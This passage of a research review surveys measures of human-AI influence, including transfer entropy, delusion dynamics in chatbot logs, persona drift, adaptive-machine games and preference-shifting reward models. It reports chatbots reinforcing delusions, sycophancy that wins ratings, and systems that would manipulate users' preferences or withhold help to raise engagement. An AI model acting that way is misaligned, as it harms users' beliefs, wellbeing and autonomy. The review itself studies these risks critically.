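One series of events *Granger-causes* another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past can provide. The usual test compares the errors of two linear predictions. *Transfer entropy* applies the same idea to uncertainty, so it can also detect nonlinear dependence. For influence from $X$ to $Y$, it is

$$T_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\text{past}}, X_{\text{past}}),$$

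where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $Y$'s next value in bits.

Suppose an AI system sends a random "yes" or "no" each turn, and a person repeats its last message 90% of the time. The person's own past messages are no help in predicting the next one, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the AI system's last message reduces this to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

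so the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits a turn. In the other direction it is zero, because the AI system's messages are random.

If the AI system instead sends "yes" 90% of the time, the transfer entropy falls to 0.21 bits, and if it always sends "yes", to zero. The person's habit of copying is equally strong in all three cases, but a log shows the habit only when the AI system's messages vary. (Empowerment, another information measure, is about the most influence an agent's actions could have rather than the influence they had.)

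Kostrubiec, Dumas and colleagues (2015), in *The Virtual Teacher (VT) Paradigm*, controlled the coupling and measured transfer entropy in the same experiments. Their virtual hand guided people towards unfamiliar rhythms, such as moving a quarter of a cycle apart. In one experiment, the hand then stopped responding to the person, who could still see it. Transfer entropy from the hand to the person initially rose. Transfer entropy generally increased when coordination became less stable. This makes sense because when two fingers move in a regular rhythm, each finger's past already predicts its next position, so the other finger's past adds little.

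The opposite error is to see influence where there is none. Suppose neither the person nor the AI system reads the other's messages. Each turn, a news site publishes a random "yes" or "no". The AI system repeats it immediately, and the person reads it one turn later and repeats it 90% of the time. The log looks exactly like that of someone copying the AI system, and the transfer entropy is again 0.53 bits. Transfer entropy can therefore include information from a common input if the input is unrecorded and reaches one system later than the other, although Kostrubiec and colleagues describe the measure as excluding such shared information.

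An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by choosing the AI system's messages at random, independently of the news. Transfer entropy then stays at 0.53 bits for the person who copies the AI system and falls to zero for the person who follows the news. In short logs, estimates of transfer entropy are also usually above zero by chance. For two parties who ignore each other and answer at random for 20 turns, the estimate would average roughly 0.07 bits.

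Simulations avoid some of these problems because the modeller knows the true coupling. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) simulate a user, a generative AI system and the user's environment. They give the AI system's state a weight of 6.0 in the user's next state when coupling is high and 0.1 when it is low. They then analyse the results with transfer entropy and related measures. This shows how the measures behave when the coupling is known, but the simulation uses no human data, so it can't show which weight is realistic.

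### Influence and synergy in language

People don't talk to chatbots in random yes-or-no messages. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, adapt transfer entropy to text by using a language model to make the predictions. They compare the probability that it gives to a message in two conditions:

$$\text{STE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(\text{message}\mid\text{conversation}) - \log_2 p(\text{message}\mid\text{conversation without the source})\big].$$

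In the second condition, the language model predicts the target message without access to the other speaker's earlier messages. The average difference is the *semantic transfer entropy*, in bits per token (a word or part of a word).

In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, semantic transfer entropy was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. A request can make a reply more predictable even when the reply is a refusal, such as "No, I already give to a children's charity." Semantic transfer entropy was lower when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean stories are unpersuasive. A high value also doesn't mean that a conversation went well. In 133 counselling sessions, the average from therapist to client was 1.62 in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality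 ones. Goodall and colleagues name human-AI interaction as a possible application but have not tested the measure on it.

Another question is whether a person and an AI system together produce something that neither could produce alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose to answer it by dividing the information that a person $P$ and an AI system $A$ carry about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

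$$I(P,A;Y) = \text{Un}(P) + \text{Un}(A) + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}.$$

Each unique part, $\text{Un}$, is available from only one source. The redundant part, $\text{Red}$, is available from either source, and the synergistic part, $\text{Syn}$, is available only from both together. Suppose the person and the AI system each know one random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the digits match. Neither digit alone gives any information about the answer, but the two together determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. If both already knew the answer, the whole bit would be redundant.

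Data provide only three equations for the four parts, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas mostly define it as the smaller of the amounts of information that $P$ and $A$ carry separately. They apply the framework to an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people answered questions alone and with an AI system. People replaced their own wrong answer with a correct joint answer on 31–38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17–19% of the easiest. They also improved on questions that the AI system couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Rosas argue that on hard questions of this kind, neither party alone carries much information about the answer, so most of the gain must be synergy.

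An AI system that can't solve a question may still provide information about the answer. On a two-choice question, a system that is always wrong reveals the right answer, and on an open question, a failed attempt may contain the right formula. Some of the gain may therefore come from the AI system's information alone. Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when the AI system reminds people of something they already knew. That follows from their definition, but most people would expect "synergy" to mean something stronger.

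They also conclude that only the human adapted, because people's results varied less from question to question than mutual adaptation would predict. But they acknowledge that a study with a single AI partner can't isolate this kind of variation.

### Four pathways in delusional conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta, Moore and colleagues, applies the logic of Granger causality to real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their logs, a total of 390,447 messages. Many of the donors belonged to a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

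The statistical model predicts each label from earlier ones. For a user's message number $t$, it is

$$\text{log-odds}_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{bot}}\,z_{\text{bot},t} + \beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},t}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how often this user endorses delusions without any recent influence. Each $z$ is a hidden ("latent") state that stores the influence of one party's earlier delusional messages, and each $\beta$ converts that influence into log-odds. A similar equation predicts the chatbot's messages, which makes four pathways in all. Every latent state follows the rule

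$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}(z_{t-1} + u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the number of new delusional messages from the party exerting the influence, and $\lambda$ sets how fast that influence fades. All the states return to zero when a new conversation starts.

| Pathway | Strength $\beta$ | Half-life in turns | Odds of delusion in the next message multiplied by | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
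| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users' influence on chatbots is stronger but briefer than chatbots' influence on users. The difference in strength is smaller than the difference in $\beta$, because influence fades once before it reaches even the next message. After this fading, the user's influence is $5.68 \times e^{-1.51} = 1.25$ and the chatbot's is $1.25 \times e^{-0.86} = 0.53$. The fourth column converts these values into odds.

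The chatbot's influence lasts longer, but it becomes the larger of the two only at the third message, when the values are 0.09 and 0.06. Added up over all later messages, one delusional message from a user influences the chatbot more (1.6) than one from the chatbot influences the user (0.9). The chatbots had more average influence in the logs because they wrote more than twice as many delusional messages as the users, though the uncertainty intervals for the two averages overlap.

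The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the largest on average. It increased the odds of a delusional message at least sevenfold in about a quarter of their messages. Chandra and colleagues' model of sycophancy does not include this influence, because their bot chooses each reply only to please the user at that moment. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that stopped flattering its user could still prolong a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written.

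To test whether influence ran in both directions, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user, so that the chatbot echoed the user but had no effect on them. The two-way model fitted much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, far more than chance could explain.

The statistic is this large partly because there is so much data. Dividing the improvement by the 180,921 user messages gives about 0.012 bits per message, which is a rough estimate of the transfer entropy from chatbot to user. The uncertainty about whether a user's message will endorse a delusion is about 0.62 bits, so knowing the chatbot's messages removes about 2% of it. The effect at particular moments could be much larger than this average.

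### Whether the chatbots caused it

The logs come from people who had severe delusional episodes and donated their conversations to a study of chatbot harm. People whose chatbot talked them out of a false belief, or who lost interest after a few messages, would not be in the sample. The results can't show how often conversations with chatbots become delusional, or whether influence works the same way in other users. Ten of the 19 participants mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and it is unknown which models the other eight used.

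The labels also contain errors. About a third of the user messages that the language model labelled as delusional were not delusional according to the majority of three human raters, and the model missed a fifth of those that the majority considered delusional. The raters agreed only moderately with each other. Random errors would usually make influence look weaker, but these errors may not be random, because the model was given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one. If a user jokingly replies "yes, exactly" to a delusional message, the model may wrongly label the reply as delusional, which would look like influence from the chatbot.

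Noisy labels can also create apparent influence when a chatbot only mirrors the user. Suppose a user has a fixed belief, which is equally likely to be delusional or not, and ignores the chatbot. The user's labels match the belief 80% of the time, and so do the chatbot's because of the mirroring. The user's last label leaves 0.904 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Adding the chatbot's last label reduces this to 0.855 bits, because it provides a second measurement of the same belief. The difference of 0.05 bits is four times the estimate from the real logs, although this chatbot has no influence. Mehta and colleagues use more than the last message, which reduces the problem, but a belief that rises and falls during a conversation could still produce some apparent influence.

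The topic of conversation is another possible hidden cause. While a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious, both are likely to write messages that count as delusional, and when the user asks for a recipe, both stop. The model has no variable for the topic, so some of the influence it measures between them may be an effect of the topic.

Mehta and colleagues also describe a rival view, citing Pierre and colleagues (2025), in which chatbots have little or no effect and users' delusions would have developed similarly without them. Radio and television have long featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them. On this view, a person might develop a delusion anyway, and the chatbot would determine only its subject, such as a conscious machine. The labels can't rule this out because they record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it or how distressed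 they were. A chatbot could also improve predictions of people's messages by giving them new things to write about, without deepening their beliefs.

Mehta and colleagues accept that prediction is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a cause, and that deliberately inducing delusions to get better evidence would be unethical. Researchers could test the chatbot's influence on itself without putting anyone at risk, by replaying a logged conversation up to a certain point and generating the next reply many times, with and without the chatbot's earlier delusional messages. If the influence is real, delusional replies should be rarer when those messages are missing. Testing the chatbot's influence on users requires people, but the experiment could be designed to protect them. For example, a company could clear the chatbot's memory in a random half of the conversations that its safety systems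 flag, and compare what the users write afterwards.

### Drift over the turns of a conversation

A chatbot that stays consistent with its own errors can move steadily away from how it is supposed to behave. Dongre and colleagues measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from GPT-4.1, which at turn $t$ is

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

Here $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give each possible next token. If GPT-4.1 gives a formal word 90% probability and an informal one 10%, while the tested model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.74 bits. A constant difference isn't drift, so the change in divergence since the first turn is more informative than its level.

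Besides the simulated service conversations, Dongre and colleagues used an eight-turn rewriting task. The tested model had to keep to three bullet points in a formal academic style, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those instructions, such as adding a personal anecdote. A model that moves away from the original instructions in this task may partly be obeying the newer ones.

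They estimate where divergence settles by fitting the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t,$$

which gives a level of $-a/b$. A negative slope $b$ is their evidence for a restoring force. Rearranging the equation gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t$. The multiplier $1+b$ is the eigenvalue, so disturbances die out only if $b$ is between −2 and 0.

Pure noise around a fixed average would give a slope of about −1. The estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B is −1.05, which shows no sign of a force beyond noise. For the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders of the goal, the estimate is −2.44. Taken literally, this means the estimated level of 17.6 is unstable, because disturbances would grow by 44% each turn and alternate in direction. Reminders also raised the estimated level for LLaMA-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7, although Dongre and colleagues report a consistent fall. These estimates appear to come from the rewriting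 task, since the levels are far higher than the averages in the service conversations. Eight turns are also too few for reliable slopes. The service conversations provide better evidence that reminders help, since reminders reduced average divergence there by 6% to 12% in all three models tested.

Other researchers have found that instructions lose influence as conversations get longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds, and Robinette and colleagues (2026), who found that compliance in several kinds of model declined systematically with longer conversations. These findings may be compatible with a constant divergence between the tested model and the reference model, because both receive the same growing conversation and could drift in the same direction.

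Newer measures use references other than a reference model. *SPASM* (2026) asks a model the same questions at several points in a conversation and measures how far the meaning of its answers has moved from a baseline answer. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses known facts about a persona and defines drift as the average probability that a model gives to incorrect values. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates its usual assistant character from other characters.

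| Measure | Reference point | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | Another model reading the same conversation | Drift that both models share |
| *SPASM* | A baseline answer | Reasonable changes of mind count as drift |
| *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* | Correct facts about the persona | Changes in tone or manner |
| *The Assistant Axis* | The usual assistant character, in the activations | Changes in other directions |

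Results on coding seem to conflict, perhaps because the studies measure drift differently. *The Assistant Axis* reports that three models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally remained stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mainly in how they described themselves and in their writing style. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. *ContextEcho* includes sessions of up to 1,500 steps, so length could also explain the difference. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual assistant style in all 23 models, but condensing the earlier part of a session did not reliably do so.

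A model whose drift levels off may still settle into an undesirable state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. It also cites evidence that drift is especially common in conversations with vulnerable users. If the user's state affects how far the model drifts, measurements from standard test conversations alone will underestimate drift for these users.

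The models in *ContextEcho* read transcripts of sessions that other models had produced. This removes the feedback, much as Kelso and colleagues did when they stopped the virtual hand from responding to the person. In a model's own session, each drifted reply would become part of the text it reads next, and the user could correct it or go along with it. Drift could then be larger or smaller than with the transcripts, but *ContextEcho* does not test this for any of the 23 models.

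## What changes when the AI system also adapts or plans ahead?

In most of the models described so far, only the person adapts. But many real systems learn from their users, and developers train some of them to get good results over a long series of interactions. The effect on the person then depends on how the system learns and what its developers train it to maximise.

### Pilots who adapt to a fixed machine

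Aviation engineers have a precise model of a person adapting to a machine that doesn't adapt back. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe a pilot who watches an error on a display, such as the gap between an aircraft's actual and desired pitch, and moves a control to keep it near zero. Let $Y_p$ describe how the pilot turns the error into control movements, and $Y_c$ how the aircraft turns control movements into motion. Pilots behave very differently with different machines, but the product of the two stays roughly the same:

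$$Y_p\,Y_c = \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the frequency of the movement, $j$ is the imaginary unit and $\tau$ is the pilot's delay. This is McRuer's *crossover model*. It means that the aircraft moves towards its target at a speed proportional to the error $\tau$ seconds ago:

$$\text{speed of correction at time } t = \omega_c \times \text{error at time } (t-\tau).$$

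The crossover frequency $\omega_c$ measures how strongly the pilot and aircraft together correct an error. If it is 2 radians per second, an error of 10 degrees leads to a correction of 20 degrees per second.

To keep this form, pilots have to compensate for whatever the machine does:

| What the control sets | Example | What the pilot responds to | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of movement | Steering a car at moderate speed | Size of the error | 0.14 s |
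| Acceleration | Turning a spacecraft without damping | How fast the error is changing | 0.43 s |
| Movement that tends to run away | Steering an oversteering car at high speed | Size of the error | 0.07 s |

McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by eye from recordings of one pilot. Still, the delays suggest that anticipating a machine's movements takes the pilot extra time.

The delay limits how strongly the pilot can correct errors. The loop is stable only if $\omega_c\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, so with a delay of 0.3 seconds, $\omega_c$ must stay below about 5.2 radians per second. At this limit, the aircraft swings back and forth every 1.2 seconds, four times the delay. When the aircraft passes through its target, the pilot is still correcting the largest error of the previous swing, and so pushes the aircraft past the target.

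Pilots have a reason to get close to the limit, because doubling $\omega_c$ halves the typical error when the target moves slowly. If a pilot with a 0.3-second delay is flying at $\omega_c = 3$ and the aircraft suddenly becomes twice as sensitive, $\omega_c$ rises to 6 until the pilot adjusts, and each full swing is about 45% larger than the last. The pilot can stop this *operator-induced oscillation* by correcting half as strongly, but people are tempted to correct more strongly when errors are large.

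Aviation specialists usually call this "pilot-induced" oscillation, although McRuer (1995) lists the aircraft's own dynamics among the main factors in severe cases. In the simplest cases, according to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), both pilot and aircraft behave in a nearly linear and unchanging way. The pilot corrects errors at first, but may start moving the controls in time with the oscillation once it has fully developed.

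The crossover model describes pilots who have already adapted, so it doesn't show how they adapt. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) adds a rule by which the simulated pilot adjusts until the control loop behaves as the crossover model predicts. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) extends this to aircraft whose controllers also adapt. The pilot's reaction delay makes adapting harder, because the pilot has to anticipate how the aircraft will have changed by the time the response takes effect.

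### A game between two learners

When both sides adapt, each one's best action depends on how the other learns. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this with three groups of 20 people. Each person moved a cursor left or right to choose a number $h$, while the machine chose a number $m$ that the person couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

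$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

for the person and

$$c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

for the machine. The person would do best at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the machine at $h = m = 0$, so their interests conflict but are not directly opposed. These formulas stayed fixed throughout, and only the machine's learning rule differed between experiments. Putting each predicted outcome into the formulas gives the costs below:

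| What the machine does | Predicted equilibrium | $h$, $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | Nash | −0.20, −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Quickly follows the person | Stackelberg, person leads | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Learns how the person reacts | Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Tries out ways of responding | Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

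In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly adjusted its number to reduce its own cost:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m - \alpha(m - h).$$

Chasnov and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ the machine never moves, and the best reply to $m = -0.2$ is $h = -0.2$. These actions form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can reduce its cost by changing only its own action. At $\alpha = 1$ the machine copies the person immediately. The person's cost is then $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, which is lowest at $h = 0.2$. The person is now the leader in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader chooses knowing how the other side will respond. A faster machine therefore helps the person here without changing its own cost.

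The second machine used a rule of the form $m = Lh$ plus a constant. It shifted the constant between two trials to see how the person reacted, then chose the slope $L$ that would be best if the person kept reacting that way. But people also adjusted to each new slope. In theory this process ends when both sides predict each other's reactions correctly, and by then the machine's cost has more than doubled. The machine did worse even though it learned people's reactions accurately, because it didn't allow for the effect of its own new rule on their behaviour.

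The third machine did allow for this. It tried two slopes in a pair of trials, compared its own costs, and moved towards the better slope. If the machine uses $m = Lh$, the person's best choice is

$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}.$$

At $L = 1$ this is 0.2, but at $L = 5/11$ it is zero, and the machine does best there. The machine doesn't need the person's cost function to find this slope. The person makes no mistake either, because $h = 0$ makes the bar as small as this rule allows. Even so, the person's cost is 20% higher than with a machine that simply follows, though a third lower than with one that stays put.

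People's behaviour mostly matched these predictions. In the first experiment, their actions at the slowest and fastest settings differed significantly from the wrong equilibrium but not from the predicted one. In the second, the slopes moved significantly towards the predicted values, but the actions did not. In the third, the machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, although its slope had not quite reached the predicted value. With 20 people per experiment, finding no significant difference is only modest evidence that a prediction is exactly right.

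The participants also had little chance to counter the machine, because they couldn't see what it was doing and each experiment lasted less than a quarter of an hour. Someone who realised that the machine was comparing slopes could deliberately respond badly to the slopes that favoured it. The machine could then learn to anticipate this, and the two could keep adapting to each other without end. Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this back-and-forth, and suggest the reason may be that both people and machines have limited computing resources.

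Researchers have also found equilibria in physical tasks. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had people play movement versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria, whereas people who played both sides themselves, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot estimates a person's cost function while helping them move. For a typical participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds. A robot could use such an estimate to help the person or to steer them, depending on its own cost function.

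### Advice that a planner withholds

The machines in these games adjust to what people have just done. A planner also predicts how its present actions will change people later. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model an AI adviser that must decide on each task whether to speak. The person's engagement $E_t$, between 0 and 1, is the probability of following advice if it comes. Engagement changes according to whether help was needed:

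$$E_{t+1} = \begin{cases} (1-\eta)\,E_t & \text{advice given, but the person would have been right alone,} \\ E_t + \eta\,(1-E_t) & \text{the person would have been wrong alone,} \\ E_t & \text{no advice, and the person was right.} \end{cases}$$

With $\eta = 0.3$, five unnecessary pieces of advice in a row reduce full engagement to 17%, even if the advice is correct. In the trust models, by contrast, a correct answer increases trust even if the person already knew it.

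Suppose a person would get a task right alone with probability $q$. Advice raises the chance of a correct decision by $(1-q)E_t$, because it helps only if the person follows it and would otherwise have been wrong. On average, it also lowers future engagement by $q\,\eta\,E_t$ compared with staying silent. In the default setting, people always get familiar tasks right and get 30% of unfamiliar ones right. Advice on familiar tasks therefore lowers engagement by $0.3E_t$ without improving accuracy, while advice on unfamiliar tasks raises accuracy by $0.7E_t$ and lowers engagement by only $0.09E_t$.

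The planner can't observe engagement directly. It infers it from the person's past results, simulates several steps ahead, and chooses the action with the highest expected number of correct decisions, giving later ones slightly less weight. In one illustrative run of 100 tasks, people were right 91% of the time with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Over a wider set of simulations, the differences between the planner and constant advice were smaller:

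| Setting | Planner | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly ($\eta = 0.1$) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| People get only 80% of familiar tasks right | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in random order | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |

When engagement changes slowly, people take longer to start listening again, so unnecessary advice does more damage. When people get 80% of familiar tasks right, the planner always gives advice and has no advantage.

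The last row suggests that the planner has to choose before observing whether the next task is familiar. If so, a much simpler policy would do about as well. In the default setting, giving advice whenever the *previous* task was unfamiliar leads to about 86% correct decisions, by direct calculation from the update rule. An adviser that could observe each task first, and gave advice only on unfamiliar ones, would reach almost 90%. Steyvers and Mayer compare their planner only with constant advice and no advice, so their results don't show that planning is better than a sensible fixed rule.

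The model also assumes that advice is always right and that people know whether they would have succeeded without it. It leaves out skill, so it doesn't count practice as a benefit of withholding advice. Steyvers and Mayer haven't tested the model on people.

How much advice the planner gives depends on its goal. Suppose a company rewarded it for engagement instead of correct decisions. In this model, withholding advice never lowers engagement, and every mistake people make without advice raises it, so the best policy would be never to give advice. People would become completely willing to follow the system, but it would never help them, and they would get 65% of their decisions right.

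### When the system can change what people want

Rewarding the planner for correct decisions works because a decision's correctness doesn't depend on the person's state of mind. Many AI systems have no such standard and are built to give people what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what it means to give people what they want if the system can also change what they want.

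One model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, the state of the world changes, and each step earns a reward. The extension adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can affect which $\theta$ comes next. Even a perfect prediction of what will happen can therefore leave open how good the outcome is, because different versions of the same person would judge it differently.

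In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it stops, he returns to his original state. Bob as he is now gives each showing a reward of −100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist would give it +100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that the system acts three times. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which disagree on what it should do:

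| Objective | Who judges | Total for showing conspiracies | Shows them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Yes |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | Yes |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | No |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | No |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, if the system leaves his development unchanged | Not allowed | No |
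| Myopic | Bob now, counting only the present step | −100 | No |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer picks | −300 or 300 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob | Worse than nothing for the original Bob | No |

Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are closest to the first objective, since people click according to what they want at that moment. Converting Bob lowers the reward by 100 once and raises it by 100 at every later step, so it increases the total reward if there are more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people who have two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second. If the second state allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will move the person into that state.

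Final reward gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence Bob, because the original Bob's objections don't count at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback can resemble this objective, which would make sycophancy a small case of the same problem. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them can earn a better rating than an unaffected judge would have given it.

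Initial reward fails as a remedy if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts. The system will then keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Optimizing initial reward can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every further step at −10.

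The more cautious objectives have different weaknesses. The natural-shifts objective can also push Derek into poetry, and it doesn't aim to help people develop beyond what they would have managed alone. The constrained objective leaves inaction as the system's only option in most of the examples. A myopic system can't plan to change people, but it may still do so by accident. It will choose clickbait, which gets more attention now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some reasons to influence people, but it also keeps the system from accounting for some of the downsides.

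ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system:

$$\text{expected reward}_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; \text{expected reward}_\theta(\text{do nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. This permits helpful influence when all versions of the person agree to it, but in Bob's case only doing nothing passes the test. It also gives a veto to versions of a person that might exist only because of manipulation. If Bob the conspiracy theorist would hate to see accurate news, the system is not allowed to show it to Bob as he is now.

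The answer in Bob's case may seem obvious because conspiracy theories are bad, but that judgement is not part of the mathematics. The numbers could be identical for someone who hates exercise at first and later loves it, yet many people would want the system to encourage that change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the problem may not determine the right objective, so designers have to make a moral judgement about which influences are acceptable.

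The examples prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, but not that every possible objective must. They use no human data, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how people move between them. In practice, designers would have to estimate these and decide what "doing nothing" means for a system that people already use every day.

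The model can't directly represent a person's wishes about being influenced. Bob might be willing to change his mind after hearing good arguments but object to reaching the same opinion through a stream of selected videos. In the model, a reward function scores what the system does in a given state of the world, but not the move from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring these moves too, to capture legitimate influence and personal autonomy more clearly.

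## How can a person's autonomy, and its loss, be quantified?

An AI system that can change what people want may satisfy them completely and still leave them with little say over their lives. To measure autonomy itself, researchers have used four quantities: how much control a person feels, how many outcomes their actions can bring about, how well they could reach goals they might have, and how much say they have in a group's decisions.

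These can differ widely for the same person. Suppose the insurance analyst's screen has four buttons for each claim: pay in full, pay in part, refuse, and refer to an investigator. If the assistant secretly ignores the buttons and settles each claim the way she would have, she may feel fully in control without influencing anything. If the buttons work but each claim comes with ten pages of explanation, she decides everything but may feel overwhelmed.

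### Felt control

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, use "autonomy" for a person's sense of control over decisions. In their model it changes at random around a trend:

$$dA_t = \mu(I)\,A_t\,dt + \sigma A_t\,dW_t, \qquad \mu(I) = 0.10 - 0.05\,I - 0.01\,I^2 .$$

Here $A_t$ is felt control, which starts at 1, and $I$ is how much the AI system explains, from 0 to 5. The function $\mu(I)$ sets the trend, and $W_t$ adds random fluctuations of size $\sigma = 0.2$. With these illustrative numbers, felt control tends to grow when $I$ is below 1.53 and shrink when it is above. Margondai and Mouloua assume that explanations make people question their own reasoning, which uses up working memory.

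A person stops using the AI system when felt control falls to a boundary $B = 0.9 - 0.1\,m$, where $m$ is the number of items they can hold in working memory. If the amount of explanation stays constant, the average time until this happens is

$$\frac{\ln(A_0/B)}{\sigma^2/2 - \mu(I)},$$

as long as the denominator is positive. For someone who can hold four items, $B$ is 0.5. At $I = 4$ the trend is −0.26, so the person stops after $0.693/0.28 = 2.5$ time units. Margondai and Mouloua take a unit to be about ten minutes, which makes 25 minutes. Someone who can hold six items lasts 43 minutes, and someone who can hold two lasts 13.

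Only felt control and the amount of information change during a session of about 100 minutes. In one version the system also adapts, explaining as fast as it can while felt control is high and stopping when felt control is low. A person who felt overwhelmed would then get no explanation of decisions she still had to approve.

No data from people support Margondai and Mouloua's model so far, though they say an experiment is under way. They simulated 5,000 users per condition with their equations and compared the results with formulas derived from the same equations. The close match shows that they did the algebra correctly, but it would have been just as close if people behaved quite differently. Their advice on how much to explain also needs checking, because they report that decisions are best at an information level of about 2.0, but their formula for decision quality peaks at 3.5 with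 the constants they give.

The equation makes felt control an awkward measure of autonomy. Any information lowers the trend, so felt control grows fastest when the system explains nothing, doubling on average every 69 minutes. Information has a benefit only in the separate formula for decision quality. Average felt control can also mislead. At $I = 1.4$, it would rise indefinitely if nobody ever stopped, because a few very confident users pull it up, yet everyone eventually reaches the boundary. The analyst would also rate her own control the same whether or not her buttons worked, as long as she didn't find out.

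### Available options

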